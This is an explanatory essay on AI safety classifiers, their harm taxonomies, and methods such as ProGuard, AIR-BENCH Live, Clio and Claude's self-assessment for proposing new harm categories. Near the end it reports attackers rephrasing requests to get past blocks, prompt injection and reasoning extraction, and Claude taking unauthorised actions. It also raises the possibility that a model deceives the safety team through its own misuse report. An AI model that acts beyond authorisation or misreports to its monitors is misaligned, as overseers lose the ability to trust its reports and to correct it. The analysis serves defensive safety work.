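# When a Safety Classifier Proposes a New Category of Harm: Testing, Approval and Drift

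## Safety classifiers and their lists of harms

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a text, image or conversation is harmful, and usually which kind of harm it involves. Companies run safety classifiers on what people type into chatbots and on the chatbots' answers. Researchers also use them to screen the huge image collections used to train other models. The kinds of harm come from a list written in advance. Each entry, called a harm category, has a name and a definition that determines which cases it covers. The organised list is called a taxonomy.

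Many recent safety classifiers are guard models, which check another model's inputs and outputs. A guard model is built on a language model, or on a vision-language model that also takes images. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023 and has since revised several times.

### One conversation, from input to action

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a real person to a chatbot and asks who it is, and the chatbot offers a name. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* to explain how Meta's guard model for images and text should behave. The guard model receives the conversation, including the photograph, along with numbered descriptions of the unsafe categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and the required answer format. It then generates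 a short text, which in this case should be "unsafe" and, on the next line, "S7", the code for Privacy, whether or not the chatbot named the right person.

According to the model card for *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the text-only version, Meta's developers use the probability of the first piece of text the model generates as the probability that the content is unsafe. Whoever runs the classifier can then choose a threshold. Lowering it causes more conversations to be classified as unsafe, even if the list of harms stays the same.

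The classifier only outputs two lines of text. Other software then withholds the chatbot's answer, stores the conversation for a reviewer, or takes no action. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two free guard models, leaves developers to decide "how, if at all, to use those conclusions".

This example has four separate parts that people often confuse. The label is "S7", the string that the classifier attached to this conversation. The category is Privacy, an entry in the taxonomy. The definition is the wording that determines what counts as a privacy violation. The action rule is the operator's decision about what happens to conversations labelled S7. Any of the four can change while the others stay the same.

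The label is the most arbitrary of them. Chi and colleagues shuffled the category numbers from one training example to the next so that the model would not memorise the format. In *AdaGuard*, a guard model for AI agents that use software tools, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) state formally that an identifier gets its meaning from the policy supplied with it and does not stand for a fixed category of risk.

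Definitions vary, even within one company. Meta's model card defines Privacy as sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Meta's instructions for developers, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, define it as sensitive, personal information about private individuals. A film star's unlisted home address fits the first definition but probably not the second, since a film star is hardly a private individual. Neither definition clearly covers identifying a famous person from a picture of their face. Chi and colleagues added that case in a note for the image version, keeping the category's code and name.

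### Lists learned in training and lists in the instructions

The older way to build a safety classifier is to train it on a fixed list of harms. As OpenAI describes it, staff gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy written in advance, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. It "never actually sees the safety policy" and instead learns whatever the unsafe examples have in common. To add a category, the developers must collect new examples and train the classifier again.

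Guard models like Llama Guard receive their list of harms in their instructions. Meta's template has a slot for the categories and their descriptions, which developers may fill with their own text. To teach their model to consider only the listed categories, Chi and colleagues deleted random categories from the instructions during training, choosing only from those the example did not violate. Later systems go further. *SingGuard* (2026) has a default taxonomy of 8 broad dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 fine-grained risk types, and an operator can use part of it, narrow or widen its rules, or write new ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also lets operators define new risk categories when they use the model. OpenAI's examples of custom categories are posts about cheating, for a gaming forum, and fake reviews, for a review site.

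So adding a category now takes a written paragraph instead of a training run. But some guard models do not follow the paragraph they are given. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught about 2% of the violations in DynaBench, a benchmark of user-written rules.

Fixed-list classifiers are still used because they are fast and cheap to run. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading models. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses both kinds. Small classifiers pick out content related to the subject, and a larger model then compares that content with a detailed taxonomy.

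### Two lists, and the case that fits neither

Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories. Thirteen come from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added one for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a chatbot uses to run programs. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (*LlavaGuard*, 2024) built LlavaGuard to judge images. It has nine categories and an entry for images that fit none of them. The table matches the two lists by subject.

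| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | S10 Hate | O1 Hate, Humiliation, Harassment |
| Violence | S1 Violent Crimes | O2 Violence, Harm or Cruelty |
| Cruelty to animals | Part of S1 | O8 Animal Cruelty |
| Sex and nudity | S3 Sex-Related Crimes; S4 Child Sexual Exploitation; S12 Sexual Content | O3 Sexual Content; O4 Nudity Content |
| Other crime | S2 Non-Violent Crimes | O5 Criminal Planning |
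| Weapons and drugs | S9 Indiscriminate Weapons; parts of S2 | O6 Weapons or Substance Abuse |
| Self-harm | S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | O7 Self-Harm |
| Disasters | No category | O9 Disasters or Emergencies |
| Reputation, privacy, ownership | S5 Defamation; S7 Privacy; S8 Intellectual Property | No category |
| Professional advice | S6 Specialized Advice | No category |
| Elections | S13 Elections | No category |
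| Misuse of code tools | S14 Code Interpreter Abuse | No category |
| Fits nothing on the list | No entry; the output is "safe" | "NA: None applying"; always rated safe |

Some of the differences come from the medium, since nudity matters more in pictures and false statements about polling hours matter more in text. Others look like choices. For example, harming an animal is its own category in LlavaGuard but takes up half a sentence of the Violent Crimes definition in Llama Guard 3. The original paper, *Llama Guard* (2023), acknowledges that no single standard existed and bases its sample taxonomy on the risks that developers commonly considered. Meta warns that these differences make guard models hard to compare, because each tends to do best on test data that match its own policy.

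Llama Guard 3 outputs a category only when the content violates it, whereas LlavaGuard assigns every image the best-fitting category and separately rates it safe or unsafe. The rating is separate because each category's definition lists both what an image should not contain and what it can contain. For example, a picture from an educational piece on historical violence can belong to O2 and still be rated safe. If an operator moves an item from one list to the other, the category's definition changes but its name stays the same.

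None of Llama Guard 3's fourteen definitions describes a chatbot that gradually persuades a lonely user to drop all their friends. A guard model that follows its instructions will print "safe" for this conversation. If it prints "unsafe" anyway, it has to attach a code that does not fit, because it has no way to report a harm outside the list.

LlavaGuard's extra entry, NA, does not solve the problem. Helff and colleagues describe it as the entry for content that raises no safety concern, so it always counts as safe. But their instructions tell the model to choose NA whenever none of the categories applies, which also covers harms missing from the list. A photograph of a stranger's medical file, for example, matches nothing in O1 to O9, so it would be labelled NA and counted as safe. GLiGuard, the small guard model from Zaratiana and colleagues, keeps every harm label that reaches a probability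 of one half. When none does, it assigns the most likely label anyway. The candidates include "benign" but not "none of these".

These lists lack a residual category, an "other" entry for cases that fit no listed category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists four categories with specific names and a fifth, "general_harms", for requests that fall under some other area of the company's usage policy. A refusal can also come back with no category, and Anthropic tells developers to treat that blank as a normal, permanent value. A residual category puts the unlisted cases in one place but does not describe what they have in common. ProGuard and Aegis 2.0 try to do so by allowing new category names.

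### What a label sets in motion

Blocking is the most familiar consequence. When a safety classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the developer's program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a field that names the category and a one-sentence explanation. In Anthropic's apps, the request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, and the user is notified. The notice follows criticism of the company for quietly downgrading certain requests, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

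A label can also mark content for review. Helff and colleagues, for example, define "Unsafe" as the rating for an image that requires further examination, so a reviewer decides what to do with the image.

Account action goes further because it applies to the person rather than a single message. Anthropic's measures include warnings, suspensions and terminations. It reported 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, and 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half. These totals do not separate bans that began with a classifier's label from other bans, so they give little more than a sense of scale.

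Labels also end up in public statistics. For January to June 2026, Anthropic listed 2,018 reports under the heading "Novel CSAM classifier", meaning child sexual abuse material that a model recognised without a match to known files. Another 12,614 reports came from matches to known files, which somebody had already confirmed as CSAM. The novel CSAM count depends on the classifier's boundary between CSAM and other material, and would change if that boundary moved.

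A classifier's decision to block a request can also affect what the customer is charged. On 9 June 2026, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told Anthropic's customers that they would not be charged for a request blocked before any output. There were three categories at the time: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction", the last for attempts to make the model reproduce its private reasoning. A later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* from the same month added "frontier_llm", for requests for help building competing AI models, and kept the no-charge policy.

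By September, Anthropic had started billing for refusals that arrive before any output if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction". Refusals under "cyber" or "general_harms", or with no category, remain free. The documentation includes a sample refusal with 412 input tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure AI usage) and no output. It is free because its category is "cyber". If the category were "bio", the customer would pay for the 412 tokens.

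Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it applies where the company measures few false positives. That principle is reasonable, but much depends on what counts as a false positive. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users, Anthropic says the biology safeguard covers a large fraction of the queries it considers dual-use, including virology and drug design, and advises against using the model for professional biology research. Under a definition that broad, a vaccine researcher's blocked question may well be correctly labelled, and the researcher would then be charged even though the classifier made no error. The checks also cover files, memory and web results, so a customer's request can be blocked over text the customer didn't type. The "frontier_llm" category enforces a restriction in Anthropic's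 commercial terms, so it is out of place on a list of harms that includes biological weapons.

The action rule changed within about three months, while the names "bio" and "reasoning_extraction" stayed the same. The list also grew from three categories to five. Bricken and colleagues had advised developers to make their programs react to the refusal and not to its category. This is sound engineering, because such a program does not break when a new category is added. But the program also handles "frontier_llm" like any other refusal from the day the category appears, so its owner never has to consider whether it should.

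In that case a company had at least put the category on its own list. A proposed category is one that a classifier or a person has suggested but that is not yet in the taxonomy. It is ratified, or approved, when someone with the authority to do so decides to add it to the taxonomy and let others act on it. The software described here does not require ratification before a program acts on a category. If a classifier can write its own category name in the field for approved categories, a program that reacts to every refusal will also react to refusals under that name. Someone may then lose an answer or an account under a category that nobody has approved.

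## How a classifier comes to propose a new category

Developers have to build in a way for new categories to be suggested. They have done this while people label training data, during training, when governments publish new rules, and once a model is in public use. The stage largely determines who names the category and whether a person sees the name before a program acts on it. The chatbot that persuades a lonely user to drop all their friends fits none of Llama Guard 3's categories, so it is a good case to try at each stage.

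### Annotators who choose "Other"

The simplest method is to ask the people who label the data. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes 34,248 samples of exchanges with language models, assembled at NVIDIA for training guard models. Twelve annotators labelled the samples using twelve core categories, such as Violence, Harassment and Profanity, and a residual category, Other. An annotator who chose Other then had to pick from a prepared set of possible harms outside the taxonomy, or type a description of the hazard, with an explanation.

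The researchers later sorted the typed descriptions into nine fine-grained categories: Illegal Activity, Immoral/Unethical, Unauthorized Advice, Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy, Fraud/Deception, Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism, High Risk Government Decision Making, Malware, and Manipulation.

An annotator reading the lonely user's conversation might have typed "cuts the user off from friends", and the researchers would probably have filed it under Manipulation. The annotator describes the harm, but the researchers name the category and decide how much it covers. In this case, the category name would omit the detail about friends, and the conversation would be grouped with high-pressure sales pitches.

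Under this method, the classifier receives the new category names afterwards and does not propose any itself. The names seem to help. Ghosh and colleagues trained a guard model on their data and found that it separated safe from unsafe content better when its instructions included the fine-grained categories as well as the core ones. They attribute this to the test data, which contained phishing, malware and unauthorised advice that the core list did not cover. This is decent evidence that the core list had gaps, but weaker evidence for each of the nine categories, which vary in quality. Malware is specific, while Immoral/Unethical could hold almost anything and is close to being a second "Other".

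It is also hard to tell how much the annotators discovered. The designers may have included some of the nine in the prepared set from the start. Annotators could also mark an unclear sample "Needs Caution" instead of safe or unsafe. Someone unsure whether an unfamiliar conversation was harmful might well have done that, and the case would then have produced no description.

The larger limit is that annotators can only name harms that appear in the material they are given. Ghosh and colleagues took their prompts from existing collections, including attempts to trick chatbots into breaking their rules and questions that a chatbot should refuse, and used a small open model, Mistral-7B, to write most of the replies. Samples of this kind are unlikely to include a gradual effort to undermine someone's friendships over weeks of chat.

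### A guard model trained on lists with gaps

In *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the classifier itself names the new category. ProGuard is a guard model for text and images, built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its taxonomy has 11 broad categories and 28 subcategories, and its training set has about 87,000 examples.

Like the developers of Llama Guard 3 Vision, Yu and colleagues delete random categories from the instructions during training, but they sometimes delete the correct one too. Suppose an example shows a chatbot manipulating a lonely user, and the correct label is "Psychological Manipulation and Inducement", one of the 28 subcategories. The model should output that category's number if it is still on the list. Otherwise, it should output that no listed category fits and generate a name for a new one.

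During training, the model produces several answers to each example, and a formula scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. An answer in the wrong format scores zero. Otherwise it gets one point for a correct safe-or-unsafe verdict on the user's message, one for a correct verdict on the chatbot's reply, and up to one for the category.

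The model earns half of the category point for judging correctly whether the right category is on the list, and loses the whole point if it gets this wrong. The other half is for giving the right number if the category is listed, and depends on the quality of the proposed name if it isn't.

To score names, Yu and colleagues wrote a synonym bank for each category. The bank for Psychological Manipulation and Inducement includes "Mental or Emotional Manipulation" and "Mind Control or Undue Influence". A separate language model converts the proposed name and each synonym into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the program measures how close they are. Call the similarity to the closest synonym $s_{\max}$ and the average similarity to all of them $s_{\text{mean}}$. Each has a threshold, $\tau$, below which it earns nothing. Written out to match the description that Yu and colleagues give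 in words, the reward for the name is:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \max\left\{\frac{s_{\max}-\tau_{\max}}{2(1-\tau_{\max})},\ \frac{s_{\text{mean}}-\tau_{\text{mean}}}{2(1-\tau_{\text{mean}})},\ 0\right\}$$

The thresholds are 0.7 for the closest synonym and 0.6 for the average. Suppose the model writes "emotional manipulation", which has a similarity of 0.85 to the closest synonym and 0.66 on average. The first term is (0.85 − 0.7) / 0.6 = 0.25, and the second is (0.66 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.075. The formula uses the larger term, so the name scores 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. With the half point for recognising the gap, the category part is 0.75.

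The average gives some credit to a model that is only roughly right. A name with a similarity of 0.72 to the closest synonym and 0.68 on average would score about 0.03 on the first term and 0.10 on the second, and it gets the higher score. Yu and colleagues set a lower threshold for the average so that the model would find the right general area first and become more precise later.

The reward pulls new names towards the vocabulary of the old taxonomy, because a name that is more exact than any synonym in the bank can score badly. "Engineered isolation from friends" describes the lonely user's case better than "emotional manipulation" does, but it probably resembles the synonyms less, so the training would discourage it.

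The other feature is the choice of examples. Three AI models labelled each one, and Yu and colleagues kept it if at least two agreed on the category, which excluded the roughly 7% on which all three disagreed. This is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but it meant that ProGuard learned about gaps mostly from content with a clear category. Content that three models put in three different categories is a good place to look for a category that doesn't exist yet.

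People designed ProGuard's taxonomy and wrote the synonyms, but no person reviews a new category name before the trained model outputs it. When ProGuard finds content unsafe, its answer contains either a number from the list or a name it has made up, and the program that receives the answer has to tell the two apart. The new name also comes without the kind of definition that listed categories have, so a second person would have no wording to check the next case against.

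### How well ProGuard fills the gaps

To test ProGuard, Yu and colleagues took seven sets of unsafe content, each with its own list of categories, and removed half of each list at random. They measured how well a model detected that the right category was missing and how well it named that category. The detection figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of missing-category cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The naming figures are the average reward for the name, rescaled from 0 to 100. Three of the sets use ProGuard's own taxonomy. BeaverTails-V is a collection of questions about images.

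| Test set | Detection: ProGuard-7B | Detection: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detection: GPT-4o-mini | Naming: ProGuard-7B | Naming: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Naming: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 64 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68 | 28 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 9 |
| ProGuard, text | 57 | 17 | 32 | 33 | 11 | 0 |
| BeaverTails-V | 63 | 43 | 51 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| ProGuard, text with image | 60 | 30 | 43 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
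| LlavaGuard | 67 | 19 | 57 | 6 | 13 | 1 |
| ProGuard, images | 58 | 15 | 48 | 19 | 5 | 0 |

ProGuard's detection scores range from 57 to 68, compared with 15 to 43 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 to 57 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Yu and colleagues explain that the two closed models tend to force unsafe content into whatever categories remain. Both models are old and neither was trained for this task, so the comparison mostly shows that ProGuard's training worked.

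ProGuard's absolute scores are less impressive than its lead. Suppose half of the test cases belonged to removed categories, and the F1 score treats those as the cases to find. A model that always answered "not on the list" would find all of them and be right half the time, which gives an F1 score of 67. ProGuard beats that on one set and roughly matches it on another. The exact figure to beat depends on the share of cases from removed categories, and a model that always gave this answer would be useless for everything else. Still, an operator would want to know how often ProGuard invents a category when a listed one would do, which an F1 score alone doesn't show.

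The naming scores are low, from 6 to 33 out of 100, and Gemini does better than ProGuard on two of the seven sets. An average of 20 could mean that one name in five was perfect and the rest worthless, or that nearly all were mediocre. The oddest result is on LlavaGuard, where ProGuard scores 67 for detection but 6 for naming. LlavaGuard's categories may be part of the reason, since several of them join separate subjects, such as "Weapons or Substance Abuse". A good name for the harm in a photograph of a gun need not mention drugs, so it could match the synonyms poorly.

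Because the score comes from a similarity formula, Yu and colleagues checked it against human judgment. For each category, they took 30 pairs of names that the model had produced during training, with scores more than 0.1 apart, and asked experts which name fitted the category better. The experts' choices matched the formula's ranking more than 80% of the time in every category, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The formula thus ranks names much as people do when the difference is clear. They did not test pairs with closer scores, or whether the better name was good enough to use.

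The main difficulty with the test is that Yu and colleagues already knew every "unseen" harm. They removed its category from the list, but they had written synonyms for it. In the three sets that use ProGuard's own taxonomy, the missing names had also appeared in the model's training data, in the lists that came with other examples. The outside sets are a fairer test because their synonyms were new to the model. Even so, Yu and colleagues built their taxonomy partly from Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails-V, and took training examples from both and from LlavaGuard.

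The test measures how well a model recovers a category that people already have. Discovering a new one would mean naming a harm that nobody has a word for, and there would be no synonym bank to score that name against. Yu and colleagues call the test an approximation in a controlled setting, and suggest using the model's names to help people expand a taxonomy or look for new risks.

### New risks from laws and official guidance

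ProGuard draws its names for new categories from single pieces of content, while *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) draws them from government documents. It updates AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark that tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests. The benchmark's taxonomy is a four-level tree whose leaves are 314 narrow risks. The classifier sorts clauses of policy documents, and a new category leads to new test questions, so it doesn't block any users.

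Software first searches 16 official sources, including the US Congress's website and China's internet regulator. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts clauses that might be relevant and translates them into English. A keyword filter keeps only clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as weapons, fraud or hate speech, and a second AI check confirms that each one describes something testable. The program drops clauses it has seen before and holds the rest for a person to review.

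Next, GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks, and an AI agent takes each risk down the tree, choosing a branch at every level. At the bottom, it either matches the risk to an existing leaf or proposes a new one. The agent sees only the leaves on the branch it has chosen, so it can propose duplicates. For example, it could take a rule against stealing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, down a branch about security or one about intellectual property. If it takes the wrong branch, it will propose a leaf that already exists elsewhere.

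A reconciliation agent compares all the matches and proposals with the full catalogue of leaves, and can move a risk to any branch or replace a proposal with an existing leaf. It outputs the results and its reasoning for human review. After the review, each matched clause is added to its leaf's file, and each accepted proposal becomes a new leaf with its own test questions.

The first run added 21 leaves, for a total of 335. They include model-weight theft, autonomous cyberattacks, violations of children's privacy, and the use of synthetic media to manipulate elections. The new leaves are based on 31 clauses, including 17 from the United States and 6 from China. Ten of the American clauses came from one document, a profile of generative AI risks by the standards agency NIST. The profile is voluntary guidance, so about a third of the material is not strictly "new regulation".

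People can intervene after the program collects the clauses, after the agents sort them, and when GPT-5.4-mini writes the test questions. The review of proposed categories is a regular part of the process. *AIR-BENCH Live* describes only the checks on the test questions as optional. If no one reviews the questions, the program keeps the first five of the eight it wrote for each risk.

It is unclear how much that review accomplishes, because *AIR-BENCH Live* gives the number of leaves added but not the number proposed, and it reports no rejections. Accepting 21 of 60 proposals would show that the reviewers were selective, whereas accepting 21 of 21 could mean either that the agents were very good or that the reviewers approved proposals without much scrutiny. The description of the benchmark as absorbing new risks "automatically and at low cost" doesn't show how selective the reviewers were.

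A new leaf counts in the results immediately. The published evaluation asked each model two questions per leaf in each of four languages, or 2,680 in all. The 21 new leaves account for 168 of these, about 6% of a model's score. GPT-5.4-mini, the small model that helps to find new risks, also helps to write the test for them and mark it. It writes the instructions for grading answers under each new leaf, using those of neighbouring leaves as a guide, and then grades the answers. Naphade acknowledges that relying on a single grader may have introduced bias.

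The advantage of this route over inventing a name is that each new category comes with a public document that people can look up. But the pipeline would miss the lonely user until an official government source mentioned the problem, and perhaps even then, because its keyword filter looks for harms that its designer already had in mind. It can also add only leaves, so a person would have to rebuild part of the tree for a harm that needed a new branch.

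### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic uses to look for patterns across large numbers of them. Clio first has a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. It converts the answers to embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse as a map. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

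A model names the clusters here too, but the names describe activities, such as generating formulaic content for search engines. They don't label the activity as harmful, so a person has to decide whether it is and whether it belongs in a category of its own. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a guard model judging one conversation at a time would have passed them all. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them.

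Anthropic also uses Clio to search for what Tamkin and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody thought to look for. Staff did this in October 2024, when Claude first became able to operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. For the elections, they had Claude pick out conversations about American politics, ran Clio on those, and read the clusters for unfamiliar harms. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which the rules already banned. The cases Tamkin and colleagues report are mainly new ways of breaking existing rules. They may have left less familiar cases unpublished, but there is little evidence that Clio finds new kinds of harm.

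Clio can also show where existing classifiers fall short. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags contained concerning content that the classifiers missed. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Such a mismatch can mean either that the list lacks a category or that the classifier is bad at detecting one already on it. The translations were an example of the second problem, because the rules already covered explicit content.

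Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category. Like ProGuard's test, this measures how well the system recovers known categories. They say Clio is no use for detecting rare events, because it looks for patterns shared by many conversations. A single case of extreme misuse would be grouped into a larger cluster.

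Clio could miss the lonely user's conversation for a different reason. If it sorts conversations by the task the user wanted done, it might label this one "advice about friendships" and group it with thousands of harmless ones. The label would leave out the harm, which is in what the chatbot did. An analyst might find the harm by having Clio describe the chatbot's behaviour instead, but an analyst who thinks to do that already suspects a problem.

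In a programme named Anthropic Insights, Anthropic let outside partners choose some of the questions by configuring runs on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each. The partners tried their settings on public data first, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions. Anthropic says it did not steer the settings based on whether the findings would make it look good. Involving outsiders has some value because a company's own staff may be slow to look for harms that its product causes.

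As of 2024, Anthropic took no automatic action based on a cluster alone. A small number of authorised staff reviewed suspicious clusters and could read the conversations and trace the accounts. Tamkin and colleagues treat a cluster as a lead that needs checking, which seems right because its title may fit only some of its conversations.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Clio needs many similar conversations before a pattern appears. In October 2026, Anthropic described a method that produces a report on every conversation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). Claude follows a short added instruction to assess the conversation after each of its replies. It states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives its reason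 in one sentence.

On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rates as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 in a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 of them, along with nearly 10,000 harmless ones. The priority score and the grouping of flags therefore matter a great deal.

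The figures also measure agreement with another, stronger classifier. If Claude spotted a harm that classifier had missed, the test would count it as a false positive. This is nearly the opposite of what a test for finding new kinds of harm should measure.

Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment helps them find emergent harms and has revealed large-scale misuse since June that other methods missed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives examples in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). One business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US clearing house for such cases. In September the flags led staff to a group that was using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

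These finds are large, but the harms are familiar. The less familiar harms in the same account are attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning to train a rival model, attempts to plant hidden instructions in text that Claude reads, and cases in which Claude took actions the user had not authorised. Anthropic's public list had included a category for extracting reasoning since June. The unauthorised actions are the most interesting, because a list of harmful requests has no obvious place for something the model did on its own.

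According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also ran an experiment similar to ProGuard's. Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list in the instructions, whereas Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data and tested whether Claude would still flag them. Claude flagged them almost as often as before and still caught more than 80% of the fraud. This suggests that Claude relies on a general understanding of harm and not only on the examples it was trained on. But the underlying model had surely read about fraud many times, so this too is recovery of a known harm. The experiment also tested whether Claude could flag a harm, which is easier than naming it.

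Anthropic's training probably discourages Claude from naming new categories. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reads the full safety rules and writes example assessments for Claude to imitate. A second round of training then scores Claude on six things, including whether it chose the right category and subcategory and how close its priority score came to the stronger model's. A category that is not among the expected answers would presumably count as a mistake. Claude has more freedom in its one-sentence explanation. For the lonely user, it might choose the nearest listed harm and then write that the chatbot had urged the user to stop seeing friends. A person would still have to notice what several such explanations had in common to identify the new harm.

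Anthropic's staff can do so because they receive the flags in groups. Each night the system groups the flags by customer organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to the safety team. This suits repeated misuse by one customer better than a harm that happens once each to thousands of unconnected people, which is probably how the lonely user's case would look.

The flags do not block anything immediately. When Anthropic tried using the assessments to stop attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered a block and rephrase it. Running the check in the background keeps attackers from getting this feedback and gives staff time to consider an unfamiliar case before anything happens to the customer.

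Because Claude learns to assess from a stronger model, it is likely to miss harms that the stronger model fails to recognise. Unauthorised actions raise a further problem, because the model that may have taken them also writes the report. A model that can deceive a user in its reply could also deceive the safety team in its assessment, and the team would then have no flag to investigate.

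## New harm, new name or error: what a proposed category might be

Suppose a classifier flags several hundred conversations like the lonely user's and proposes a category for them called "engineered isolation from friends". This plausible-sounding proposal has at least five possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| What the proposal is | What lies behind the name | Sensible response |
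|---|---|---|
| An artefact of the model or its data | The chats all come from one role-play app, and the model is reacting to the app's opening text | Reject it and correct the data |
| A mixture of several categories | Some chats isolate the user, some extract money and some only flatter | Split it |
| An old category renamed | "Psychological manipulation" is already on the list and covers the same chats | Keep the old name and record the new one as a synonym |
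| An old harm by a new means | Controlling partners have long done this to people, and now a chatbot does it | Widen the existing definition, or write the one that was missing |
| A harm not seen before | The chats injure people in a way that has no precedent | Write a new category |

### Telling the five apart

An artefact is the easiest of these to rule out. Testers can repeat the grouping with another model and fresh conversations, and vary the suspicious feature on its own. In the role-play example, they would remove the app's opening text and see whether the classifier still reports isolation. They would also keep the opening text but rewrite the chatbot's replies so that it encourages the user to call a friend. If the result depends on the replies and not on the opening text, the classifier is detecting isolation. Two models can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on similar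 text can share a mistake. If they disagree, the stronger model may have detected something the weaker one missed. People therefore need to read a sample of the conversations, preferably before they see the proposed name.

A group can pass this check even though its members have no single feature in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes how Goodman found this flaw in a method for working out things' properties from their similarities alone. For example, in one conversation a chatbot flatters the user and belittles their friends. In another, it belittles their friends and asks for money. In a third, it asks for money and flatters the user. Any two of these share a feature, but no feature appears in all three. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community. A program that groups conversations by similarity, as Clio does, could easily produce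 such a group.

To test for a mixture, a reviewer tries to write one sentence that is true of every case in the group and false of most cases outside it, without using "or" or a word as broad as "harmful". If nobody can, the proposal is probably a mixture. Goodman also described the reverse problem, in which two features always occur together. If every chatbot in the data that isolates its user also flirts, similarities alone cannot separate isolation from flirting. The reviewer would have to find or write a conversation that has one without the other.

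Next, the reviewer compares the proposal with the existing categories. Two groups of labellers sort the same cases, one using the old definition and the other using the new. If they pick out nearly the same cases, the proposal is a new name for an old category. If the new definition picks out only some of the old category's cases, it describes a subcategory. When a proposal is only a name, like ProGuard's, somebody has to write a definition before the labellers can start.

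The last test separates an old harm done by a new means from a new harm. The reviewer deletes the means from the description and asks whether the remaining harm is familiar and whether the usual response to it would still work. Without the chatbot, the lonely user's case becomes "someone persuades a lonely person to drop all their friends". People have long done that to each other, so the harm is old, although Llama Guard 3 has no category for it. The usual response may still need to change, because one chatbot can do this to thousands of people at once.

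This boundary is the least sharp of the four. Any harm counts as old if it is described generally enough, for example as "someone was hurt". A workable rule is to describe the harm in enough detail that a person knows what to do about the case.

### Mirror life, generated imagery and "AI psychosis"

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one of the two forms. Mirror life would be an organism made from the opposite forms. It is still hypothetical (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*), but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists have warned of the danger to living things. Their main worry is that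 immune systems, which evolved to recognise molecules of the usual form, might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

The check for artefacts requires cases to examine, and there are none for mirror bacteria. A classifier could collect requests for help with building a mirror bacterium, but no number of requests would show that the organism is dangerous. That conclusion comes from biologists' arguments. "Organisms built from mirror-image molecules" is a better definition of the category than "mirror biology", which would also include research on mirror-image molecules that could lead to better medicines.

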